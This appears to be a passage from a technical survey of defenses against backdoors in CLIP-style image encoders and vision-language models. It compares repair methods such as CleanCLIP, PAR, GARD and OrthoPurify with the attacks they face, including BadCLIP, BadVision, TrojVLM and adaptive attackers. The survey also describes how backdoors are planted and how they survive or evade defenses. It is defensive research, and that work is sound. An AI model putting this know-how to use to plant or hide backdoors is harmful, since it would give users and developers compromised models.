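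Web-scale training uses far more data than these tests. The 12-million-pair dataset is only 3% of the size of the 400-million-pair dataset OpenAI used for CLIP. Computing the density scores should still be practical at that scale, because the filter works on one batch at a time. Scoring 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four data-center graphics cards, so 400 million would take about 43 hours. Training the first model takes more compute, and the developer has to do it on the untrusted data before filtering can begin.

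## Can a backdoor be removed from a trained encoder?

Fine-tuning on clean data can often remove a backdoor from a trained encoder, even if the user has neither the original training data nor the trigger. The repair usually lowers clean accuracy by a few points. Most of the methods below later failed against triggers or models that their developers hadn't tried.

### Re-learning images and captions separately

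Fine-tuning CLIP on clean pairs with its usual loss barely weakens a backdoor. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models on 3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models this way on 100,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate (ASR) of a patch trigger stayed at 99.8%. The clean pairs don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts what the model has learned about it.

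CleanCLIP adds a second loss that compares each image with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with an altered copy of itself. For a batch of $N$ pairs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_j,\tilde I_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_j,\tilde I_k)/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(T_j,\tilde T_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(T_j,\tilde T_k)/\tau)}\right]$$

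$$\mathcal{L}=a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

Here $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of image $j$ and its caption, $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ are the embeddings of their altered copies, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The altered copies are a strongly distorted version of the image and a version of the caption with some words changed. The weights $a$ and $b$ both default to 1.

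The new loss never compares an image with a caption, so the encoder has to embed each image based on its own content. As the weights adapt, the link between the trigger and the attacker's captions should fade, because nothing in the clean data maintains it. The CLIP loss keeps images and captions aligned. Both losses are necessary. With the new loss alone, the ASR fell below 1%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 19% to 11–13%.

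With both losses, Bansal and colleagues got these results:

| Trigger | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% → 10.5% | 19.1% → 18.1% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 99.5% → 9.8% | 18.3% → 18.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% → 0.1% | 18.8% → 18.7% |
| Patch on images that fit their captions | 83.6% → 11.1% | 19.3% → 19.0% |

Accuracy is low throughout because 3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP. The team also poisoned OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it. CleanCLIP then lowered the ASR from 94.6% to 17% using 250,000 clean pairs, and accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. Patches were the hardest triggers to remove with little data. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked half the time.

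A user who only needs a classifier has the simpler option of fine-tuning the image encoder on labeled data. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 ImageNet images, the attack success rate fell to 0.2% or less for all four triggers. However, this kind of fine-tuning activates Jin and colleagues' dormant backdoor, so it isn't safe against every attacker.

### Where CleanCLIP fails

BadCLIP, a 2024 attack, optimizes its trigger patch on the model to be poisoned, moving the embeddings of triggered images closer to those of the target's images and captions. The attacker also keeps the model's weights close to the original ones. Poisoning therefore needs to change the model only slightly, which probably leaves little for clean fine-tuning to undo. BadCLIP had a reported ASR of 89.6% after CleanCLIP.

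That figure depends on CleanCLIP's settings. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) retuned the learning rate and batch size and lowered it to 40.1% with nearly the same clean accuracy. This is much better, but a trigger that works on two images in five is still a serious problem.

The pre-training objective also affects whether a backdoor can be removed. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) poisoned CLIP models using datasets of 3 million and 6 million pairs. They trained some models with the CLIP loss alone and others with the CLIP loss plus a self-supervised loss like CleanCLIP's. CleanCLIP worked on the models trained with the CLIP loss alone, but even after extensive tuning it could not remove the backdoor from the others without a significant loss of accuracy.

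A likely reason is that the second kind of model had already learned to satisfy CleanCLIP's extra loss while it was learning the backdoor, so applying the same loss again changes it little. Bansal and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they trained on poisoned data with the combined loss, three of their four attacks still had an ASR of at least 88%. Because the extra loss also improves zero-shot accuracy, the more accurate models are harder to repair.

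Singh and colleagues also found a weakness in CleanCLIP's image distortions. They suspected that CleanCLIP removes noise triggers because its distortions already include something like random noise. So they replaced the noise in the triggers with structured patterns: colored stripes, faint triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in red. After CleanCLIP, the ASR was about 14% for a noise patch but 62.3% for a striped patch.

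Two further tests support their explanation. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's distortions lowered the ASR of stripes blended over the whole image from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the ASR of the red text fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. CleanCLIP can therefore handle a trigger the defender anticipated, which is of limited use when the attacker chooses the trigger. Raising the weight of the self-supervised loss as high as 1,000 did not remove the striped patch either. Bansal and colleagues had found that a higher weight steadily lowered the ASR, but they tested a blended trigger.

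CleanerCLIP, a later variant of CleanCLIP, uses counterfactual augmentations, which are meant to change what an example means rather than just distort it. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods against the BadCLIP attack. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the attack success rate was 21.2% after CleanerCLIP and 75.2% after CleanCLIP. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), it was 64.6% after CleanerCLIP.

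### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

CleanCLIP did remove most of the striped patch's effect when Singh and colleagues raised its learning rate. The ASR fell to 16.8%, at the cost of about eight points of clean accuracy. They concluded that the repair came from moving the weights far from their poisoned values, not from the self-supervised loss. Their own method, PAR, makes this movement an explicit goal. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and rewards the model under repair for producing different embeddings:

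$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}_{[S_I\le\theta]}\,S_I+\mathbb{1}_{[S_T\le\theta]}\,S_T\Big),\qquad S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|u_n-u_n^{P}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $u_n$ is the embedding of image $n$ in the model under repair, and $u_n^P$ is its embedding in the poisoned copy. $S_T$ is the same average distance for captions. The indicators switch off a distance term once it exceeds the threshold $\theta$, and the CLIP loss then restores accuracy.

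The distance cannot exceed four. All embeddings have length 1, so

$$\|u-u^P\|_2^2=\|u\|^2+\|u^P\|^2-2u^\top u^P=2-2\cos(u,u^P)$$

The distance is at most 4, because the cosine is at least −1. Training subtracts the distance from the loss, so without an upper limit it could lower the loss forever by pushing embeddings apart. Singh and colleagues set $\theta$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08. A repaired embedding is then roughly at a right angle to the old one, so embeddings stored before the repair become useless.

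Distance alone doesn't guarantee a repair. Flipping the sign of every embedding in both encoders would produce the maximum distance of four, yet every image-caption similarity would stay the same and the backdoor would survive. Gradient descent evidently doesn't take this route in practice, but the case for PAR rests on its results. With a ResNet-50 and 250,000 real pairs, they were as follows:

| Trigger | ASR, no defense | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, PAR |
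|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Blended stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Red text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Slight warping | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% |

CleanCLIP and PAR both lowered clean accuracy by three to five points. PAR worked better against every trigger that CleanCLIP did not remove, but the striped patch and BadCLIP remained dangerous. Raising the threshold lowers the attack success rate further but also reduces accuracy more.

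PAR also works with only synthetic pairs, whose images come from a text-to-image model, so the user doesn't have to find pairs that are certainly clean. In a ViT-B/32 with the striped patch, 250,000 real pairs lowered the ASR from 99.1% to 50.1%. The same number of synthetic pairs lowered it to 15.9%, and 500,000 lowered it to 3.7%. Synthetic pairs reduced clean accuracy more, from 59.8% before the repair to 50.0% with 250,000 pairs and 48.0% with 500,000, compared with 54.4% for real pairs.

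Singh and colleagues ran a mild adaptive test. They repaired a model, poisoned it again with the same blended stripes, and applied PAR a second time. PAR could have returned to the original poisoned model, which is far from the newly poisoned one and has a low CLIP loss. It didn't, and the ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1%. An attacker who knows about PAR would more likely train a backdoor to survive its loss, which this test didn't try. The second repair also lowered clean accuracy to 48.2%, from 58.6% at the start.

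### Finding the target first

Sun and colleagues return to trigger inversion in InverTune, a three-step method. Trigger inversion needs a target class, so they supply a list of candidates, such as the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, and work out which one the attacker chose.

**Target identification.** InverTune computes a single adversarial perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. In a clean model, the wrong answers should spread over many classes. In a backdoored one, they concentrate on the target, because the backdoor offers an easy way to change the model's answer. InverTune therefore picks the class whose share of predictions rises most:

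$$y_t=\arg\max_y\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

When the target was "mushroom", its share rose by about 97 points. The runner-up was "agaric", a kind of mushroom, with about two.

InverTune then reconstructs the trigger by searching for a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. It optimizes them so that the patched image's embedding matches that of the target's caption. Other loss terms keep the embedding close to the original, the image visually similar and the mask small. The recovered triggers had attack success rates of 76% to 91%.

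Activation tuning compares the network's activity on clean images and on images with the recovered trigger. It selects the layers that differ most, groups their neurons by how strongly they react, and fine-tunes only the most affected group. Fine-tuning makes these neurons respond alike to both kinds of image while preserving the similarities between clean images and captions.

In Sun and colleagues' tests, InverTune lowered BadCLIP's ASR from 98.4% to 0.5% and the ASR of five other attacks to about 1% or less. Clean accuracy fell by at most about five points with a ResNet-50 and by seven with a ViT-B/16. The method used 50,000 images, though the tuning step needed only 64. Trigger inversion was essential. When the team fine-tuned with the adversarial perturbation itself, the average ASR was still 53%.

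InverTune's later steps depend on its first step finding the right target. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *GARD* how that first step can fail. InverTune searches for the target with a perturbation confined to a patch, which suits a backdoor triggered by a patch. It correctly identified "banana" as the target of a BadCLIP attack that used a patch. When they replaced the patch with a faint pattern covering the whole image, InverTune identified "screen" instead, and the repair lowered the ASR only from 93.8% to 72.6%. When they gave InverTune the correct target and changed nothing else, the ASR fell to 3.5%.

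### Probing without a target

Wang, Cai and colleagues propose GARD, a defense that does not estimate the target or the trigger. They based it on an experiment with two backdoored ViT-B/32 encoders. One carried BadVision, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, and the other carried BadCLIP, whose trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. They altered each of 256 clean images in two ways. A global probe changed every pixel slightly, and a local probe replaced a 32 × 32 pixel square in the center. They optimized both probes, without using the target, to move the image's embedding as far as possible. They then measured how much more each probe raised the probability of the target class than a random probe did.

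| Backdoor | Rise under the global probe | Rise under the local probe |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole image) | 30.61 points | 0.03 points |
| BadCLIP (patch) | 0.11 points | 3.43 points |

The rise of 3.43 points, though small, was the largest among all 1,000 classes. BadCLIP's target ranked only 147th under the global probe. The local probe also exposed the patch backdoor, even though the probe was four times as large as the real trigger and in a different place. A defender therefore needs the right kind of disturbance but doesn't need to match the trigger's exact form.

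GARD turns these probes into a repair. For each clean image $x$, it takes six gradient steps to find a global disturbance $\delta$ that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255 and maximizes

$$1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the image encoder. It finds a patch in the same way. It then fine-tunes the model with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{g}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{p},\qquad \mathcal{L}_q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i^{q}),\,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

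where $q$ is either $g$ or $p$ and $x_i^q$ is image $i$ with the global or the local disturbance. Training treats the clean embedding $f(x_i)$ in this loss as a fixed anchor, so it pulls the disturbed embedding back instead of pulling the clean one away. The two steps alternate, and each new round of probes looks for whatever weakness remains.

Wang, Cai and colleagues tested six attacks on two image encoders, and GARD lowered the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% in all 12 cases. It needed both its local and global probes to do this. Without the local probe, BadCLIP's ASR was still 99.8%, and without the global probe, BadVision's was still 36.6%. In the same tests with a ViT-B/32, BadVision's ASR was 55.7% after InverTune, and BadCLIP's was 77.5% after CleanCLIP.

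GARD used only 20,000 labeled ImageNet images. When the other methods were limited to the same images, PAR left BadCLIP with an ASR of 99.9%, so PAR is unreliable for a user with little clean data. GARD's clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points with the ViT-B/32 but by up to 6.2 with a ResNet-50. These figures may slightly overstate GARD's performance, because it trained on the same 1,000 classes that the test uses. In a separate test on matching images to captions, GARD trained on ordinary image-caption pairs. The highest ASR in that test was 2.6%, but clean performance fell by almost eight points for one attack.

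The images used for the repair must all be clean. Adding one BadCLIP image with the target's label to the 20,000 clean images raised the ASR after the repair from 0.8% to 19.0%, and adding two raised it to 68.7%. PAR seems more tolerant, since it still lowered the ASR of blended stripes from 95.6% to 10.7% with 50 poisoned pairs among its 250,000. But blended stripes are easier to remove than BadCLIP's trigger, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

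GARD's adaptive tests are more demanding than PAR's. In one, the attacker repeatedly copied the model during training, applied two GARD updates to the copy, and adjusted the backdoor to survive them. In the other, the attacker trained the model so that GARD's probes would move its embeddings as little as possible, which weakens the signal for the repair. Wang, Cai and colleagues ran both tests on BadCLIP and BadVision. GARD reduced the backdoors' ASR from at least 97% to below 0.8%.

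This is good evidence, but a full repair takes about 3,100 updates, and training a backdoor to survive two of them may do little to help it survive the rest. An attacker with more computing power could simulate a longer repair. GARD disturbs only images, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a backdoor in CLIP's text encoder that is triggered by words.

### Encoders trained on images alone

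An image-only encoder has no captions to realign. SSL-Cleanse instead repairs such encoders with the triggers it recovers, so the repair depends on how well it recovers them. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar repair with the patches that DECREE finds. Against the BadEncoder attack, the average ASR was still 78% after the repair, so a patch may be good enough to detect a backdoor but not to remove it.

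MIMIC trains a new encoder instead of repairing the suspect one. The new encoder, called the student, has the same design but starts from random weights. It learns to imitate the suspect encoder, called the teacher, on 2,000 clean images. This technique, knowledge distillation, is appealing because the student inherits no weights and is never trained on images containing the trigger.

That turns out not to be enough. A student that only copied the teacher's embeddings and trained on the usual contrastive loss still had an ASR of 69%. Clean images may contain bright patches that partly resemble the trigger, a white square, and so pass on some of the teacher's reaction to it. MIMIC therefore also makes the student attend to the same parts of clean images as the teacher, layer by layer:

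$$\mathcal{L}=d\big(F(x),F'(x)\big)+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\lambda_2\sum_{l}\beta_l\left\|\frac{A_l}{\|A_l\|_2}-\frac{A'_l}{\|A'_l\|_2}\right\|_2$$

Here $F$ is the teacher, $F'$ is the student, $d$ is the cosine distance and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss. The maps $A_l$ and $A'_l$ show how strongly layer $l$ responds to each region of the image in the teacher and the student, respectively. A small extra network uses clean images to estimate the mutual information between each layer's output and the teacher's final embedding, and layers with more mutual information get a larger weight $\beta_l$.

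Han and colleagues prove that this information never decreases from one layer to the next, so they give the last layers the most weight. The proof assumes only that each layer takes its input from the one before. It applies to any such network, with or without a backdoor, so it can't show that the last layers are free of harmful behavior. The evidence for the weighting is an experiment in which the attack success rate rose without it.

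MIMIC lowered the average ASR of BadEncoder from 97.7% to 8.1%, and that of SSL-Backdoor from 50.7% to 9.8%. The backdoor doesn't cause all of the remaining ASR, because a clean classifier also gives the target label to some triggered images. Clean accuracy rose slightly on average but fell by up to four points on some tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 2,000 images left an ASR of about 17% for both attacks and resulted in lower accuracy than MIMIC.

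The adaptive test provides little evidence because the adaptation weakened the attack itself. The attacker tried to make clean and triggered images look alike in terms of mutual information, which reduced the ASR to 33% before MIMIC lowered it further to 12%. A better-designed trigger may be harder to remove by distillation. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) describes BLTO, an optimized trigger that stayed effective after an earlier form of distillation, but nobody seems to have tried MIMIC on it. MIMIC's tests also used small encoders and small images. Training a student the size of CLIP's image encoder from random weights would surely take far more than 2,000 images.

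### Choosing a repair

The table compares the methods. The accuracy figures come from different models and tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Clean data | Assumption about the trigger | Clean accuracy lost | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 100,000–250,000 pairs | None stated, but works best if the trigger resembles its distortions | About 1 point at first, up to 8 in later tests | Structured triggers, BadCLIP, models trained with a self-supervised loss |
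| CleanerCLIP | 500,000 pairs in Sun and colleagues' tests | None stated | 1–8 points | BadCLIP on a ViT-B/32 |
| PAR | 250,000 pairs, real or synthetic | None | 3–9 points at first, up to 11 in later tests, 10–12 with synthetic pairs | Striped patch, BadCLIP, small clean sets |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | A patch can expose the target, which is on the class list | Up to 7 points at first, up to 8 in later tests | Triggers spread over the whole image |
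| GARD | 20,000 labeled images | In the image, and exposed by a global or local probe | Up to 6 points, or 8 in caption matching | One or two poisoned images in the clean set |
| MIMIC | 2,000 images | None | Up to 4 points | None found, but tests cover only small encoders |

On current evidence, GARD is the best choice for a user with a small, carefully checked set of labeled images. PAR suits a user with no trusted data because it needs only synthetic pairs.

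Deciding whether to repair a model at all is harder, because repair lowers accuracy just as much if the model was clean to begin with. When Singh and colleagues applied PAR to a clean CLIP model, its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%. Users can measure this loss of accuracy, but they can't measure the ASR without knowing the trigger. Verma and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to know when to stop fine-tuning.

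## What can be done for language models that read images?

Defenders can filter a multimodal language model's training data, repair its weights, or blank out suspicious parts of an image at run time. The most successful repair method lowered the attack success rate to zero on two open models, but its default setting fails against an attacker who knows about it. Researchers have tested most of these defenses only against triggers in the image, even though words make more reliable triggers.

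### Where the backdoor sits and what it produces

An attacker can hide a backdoor in the vision encoder, the language model, or the connector, which turns the encoder's output into visual tokens for the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, which most of the tests below use, the connector is a two-layer network that produces 576 visual tokens per image.

Since the output is free text and not a label, the attacker has a wide choice of targets. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on these models, sorts the targets into five categories:

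- **Targeted refusal:** the model declines to answer.
- **Malicious injection:** the model answers normally and then adds the attacker's text.
- **Jailbreak:** the model follows harmful instructions.
- **Concept substitution:** the model calls one thing by the name of another.
- **Perceptual hijack:** the model describes a picture the attacker chose instead of the one it received.

In one experiment, BackdoorVLM trained different parts of a model on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned, with an image patch as the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each target.

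| Part trained | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and connector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *TrojVLM* that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the connector, using an older model, BLIP-2. When the image contains their trigger, the model inserts the attacker's phrase into a caption that otherwise still describes the image. They compute the ASR by counting the outputs that contain the exact phrase. A defender doesn't know the phrase, so they can't do the same count. Checking whether the caption fits the image would help little, because most of the caption does.

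With only about 1% of examples poisoned, text triggers worked at least 97% of the time for every target except concept substitution, on both LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. At the same poisoning rate, an image patch almost never produced a refusal. When an attack combined text and image triggers, the models mostly learned the text. For refusals, the text part alone worked at least 99.8% of the time and the image part alone never did. BackdoorVLM tests no defenses and lists this as a limitation.

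### A shared encoder with a backdoor

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, the attack that GARD reduced to an ASR below 1%. BadVision targets the encoder, making it give any image with a faint pattern nearly the same features as a picture chosen by the attacker. The language model then describes that picture. With the Mona Lisa as the target, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman in a museum. LLaVA can also answer follow-up questions consistent with that description, so defenders have no fixed phrase to look for.

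The attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on five datasets, with both a CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and an EVA encoder in MiniGPT-4. Any model that keeps the tampered encoder frozen, as LLaVA does, inherits the backdoor. When Liu and Zhang moved the tampered encoder from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter one, the attack still worked every time without further training. The same risk applies to vision-language-action models, which control robots.

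DECREE missed both encoders because the patches it recovered covered 22% and 50% of the image, well above its 10% threshold. The triggered embeddings do cluster tightly. But during training, the attacker searches, as DECREE does, for other patterns that would pull embeddings together, and trains the encoder to treat them as a clean encoder would, so that only the real trigger leads to the cluster.

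If the encoder is supposed to be a public one, a simpler check is to compare its checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, with that of the official release. This exposes a tampered copy of OpenAI's CLIP, but it doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker or if a developer fine-tuned the encoder for a good reason.

### Filtering the training data by attention

Most other attacks poison the examples used for fine-tuning. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, filter these examples using the model's own attention. They found that a trigger concentrates attention on a part of the image with no relevant content, which lowers the entropy of the attention:

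$$H=-\sum_{j}a_j\log a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of attention that goes to visual token $j$. If attention is spread evenly over 576 tokens, the entropy is about 6.4. If four tokens get 90% of the attention and the others share the rest evenly, the entropy is about 2.2. The filter needs no clean data or second model.

Their tests used a small black square as the trigger, and a pattern spread over the whole image may not concentrate attention in the same way. In BackdoorVLM's heatmaps of the vision encoder, attention was focused on a patch trigger but more spread out when the trigger was a picture blended over the image. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) instead measure how attention is divided among the system instructions, the image and the user's question, and report that poisoned examples disturb this balance whatever form the trigger takes.

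Some newer models write by diffusion, filling in missing words over several steps. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes hiding some visual tokens from these models so that the trigger no longer works. The backdoored model then rewrites the poisoned answers itself, and the developer fine-tunes it on the new ones.

### Comparing two views during training

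Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, keep the poisoned examples but change the training. They make a second view of each image by masking, shuffling or adding noise to a patch that covers 1% to 5% of it. A backdoored model should give the attacker's answer for both views, so the training penalizes outputs that are too similar:

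$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}+\frac{\lambda_2}{|\Omega|}\sum_{t\in\Omega}\mathrm{sim}(p_t,\tilde p_t)+\frac{\lambda_3}{|\Omega|}\sum_{t\in\Omega}\max(0,\,H_0-H(p_t))$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$ keeps the model's internal features similar for the two views. $\Omega$ is the set of token positions in the answers, and $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t$ are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible token at position $t$ for the two views. The last term penalizes overconfidence, which here means that the entropy $H(p_t)$ is below the threshold $H_0$. If $H_0$ is 0.3, a 99% to 1% split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.056 and a penalty of 0.244, while an even split has an entropy of 0.693 and no penalty.

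The loss also penalizes correct behavior in clean models, which should give nearly the same answer when a small patch changes and should be confident when the next word is obvious. This may be why the defense lowered OpenFlamingo's score on clean images from 98.9 to 89.4 on CIDEr, which measures how well captions match those written by people.

The protection is also weak. With 5% poisoned data, the defense lowered the ASR of six attacks on OpenFlamingo from 97–99% to 27–59%. Results on Otter and BLIP-2 were similar. Fang and colleagues write that triggers that adapt to each image remain harder to suppress, but the lowest ASR in their results, 27.1%, was for such a trigger. The method roughly doubles training computation.

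### Removing hijacked directions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repair a model after fine-tuning in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. Their method, OrthoPurify, examines the weight update, the difference $\Delta W$ between a fine-tuned weight matrix and the original one. They found that poisoned and clean fine-tuning change the weights in mostly the same directions, but a few directions in the poisoned update are nearly at right angles to the clean ones. Removing these directions disables the backdoor.

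The defender rarely has a clean version of the fine-tuned model to compare with. OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute by fine-tuning the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. This is enough because the main directions of the update settle within about two steps. For each weight matrix, the method then takes the ten strongest input directions of both updates, $V_{\text{bd}}$ for the suspect model and $V_{\text{pb}}$ for the substitute, and computes the angles between them:

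$$V_{\text{bd}}^\top V_{\text{pb}}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^\top$$

This is a singular value decomposition, which rotates the two sets of directions by $P$ and $Q$ so that they pair up as closely as possible. OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked, collects these directions in a matrix $D$, and subtracts their part of the update:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,D D^\top$$

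Suppose a matrix has three inputs, and we compare two directions instead of ten. The clean update uses inputs 1 and 2, while the suspect update uses inputs 1 and 3:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The angles are 0° for input 1, which both updates share, and 90° for input 3, which only the suspect update uses. The repair therefore removes the third column.

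OrthoPurify lowered the ASR to zero for six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in both captioning and question answering. It took 46 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples left an ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks on LLaVA's captions. The choice of directions to remove matters, since removing the same number at random left an average ASR of 37% to 71%. Performance on clean images usually changed little, but when Yang, Zhou and colleagues applied OrthoPurify to a clean LLaVA model, its question-answering score fell from 71.0 to 66.9.

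The method also worked on a vision encoder backdoored with BadVision, where it lowered the attack success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%. Even without the trigger, 2.7% of captions counted as successful attacks.

In the adaptive test, the attacker penalized changes outside the clean directions, which makes the angles smaller. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for a patch trigger in LLaVA-1.5.

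| Attacker's penalty weight | No defense | Threshold 50° | Threshold 30° | Threshold 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 0.27 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

Yang, Zhou and colleagues recommend a threshold of 50° by default and a lower one if the defender suspects an adaptive attacker. But a defender usually can't know whether the attacker is adaptive, so a threshold near 20° looks like the safer default. That threshold lowered the CIDEr score by up to 8.5 points in these tests, probably because it also removes some useful directions.

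OrthoPurify also requires original weights that the defender can trust. If an attacker planted the backdoor before fine-tuning, it isn't in the update, so subtracting part of the update can't be expected to remove it.

### Taking attention away from the trigger

A user can also defend a model while it answers, without changing its weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that altering the pixels barely weakened a backdoor in LLaVA. When they instead made the model attend equally to all visual tokens, the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still fully visible. They explain that the trigger's tokens take attention away from the user's prompt.

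Their defense, CleanSight, measures this in the middle layers, where the model combines image and text. For each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer), it computes

$$S=\frac{\text{attention to visual tokens}}{\text{attention to prompt tokens}}$$

CleanSight measures how many standard deviations each ratio is from its average on clean inputs. For example, if one head's ratio averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a triggered image raises it to 1.5, that head is ten standard deviations from normal. CleanSight combines the deviations of all the heads into one distance and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile for clean inputs, which implies a false alarm rate of about 1%. For flagged inputs, it blocks attention to the visual tokens that attracted too much, and the model continues without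 them.

PurMM, by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), starts from the same observation. In each layer, it clusters the visual tokens by how much attention they receive and marks those in the highest-attention cluster as suspects. Because triggers mainly distort attention in the deeper half of the layers, PurMM keeps a token as a suspect only if that token or one next to it is marked there. It then sets the remaining suspects' vectors to zero and has the model answer again. Some cluster always receives the most attention, so PurMM also blanks some tokens in clean images, but Jiang and colleagues report that this does not harm clean performance.

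Yang, Zhou and colleagues compared both methods with OrthoPurify on LLaVA-1.5:

| Defense | ASR, patch with fixed answer | ASR, TrojVLM | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% | 1.5 s |
| PurMM | 0% | 50.0% | 4.7 s |
| CleanSight | 0% | 11.7% | 2.2 s |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 1.5 s |

OrthoPurify's developers think TrojVLM is harder to catch because it only inserts a phrase into a normal caption, which disturbs attention less. They ran the comparison themselves, but three of them also worked on CleanSight, so they had little reason to make CleanSight look bad. Neither attention method is designed for a backdoor like BadVision, whose tampered encoder changes what the visual tokens represent. The language model may still attend to those tokens normally.

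Both methods need access to the model's internal activity. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a black-box alternative, which changes the meaning of the user's prompt and checks whether the answer and the model's confidence change with it. A fixed refusal fails this check because it stays the same whatever the question. BadVision would probably evade this defense too, because its false answers depend on the question.

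### Activating a text backdoor with an image

Removing triggers from the user's text doesn't make a model with a text backdoor safe. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image can activate a backdoor planted using only words. The language model receives words and visual tokens as the same kind of vector, so an attacker can slightly alter an image to make one of its visual tokens resemble the trigger word's vector. The paper calls this "backdoor infection", though nothing spreads within the model and its weights stay the same.

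The attack worked on versions of LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, the image trigger raised the ASR by up to 330% relative to the original. The attacker has to know the original trigger and have the model's weights, so openly published models are most at risk. Inspecting the vision encoder would reveal nothing, because the attack doesn't change it. Removing the backdoor from the language model should stop both triggers, but OrthoPurify's published tests cover only backdoors planted with images.

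### How current the tested models are

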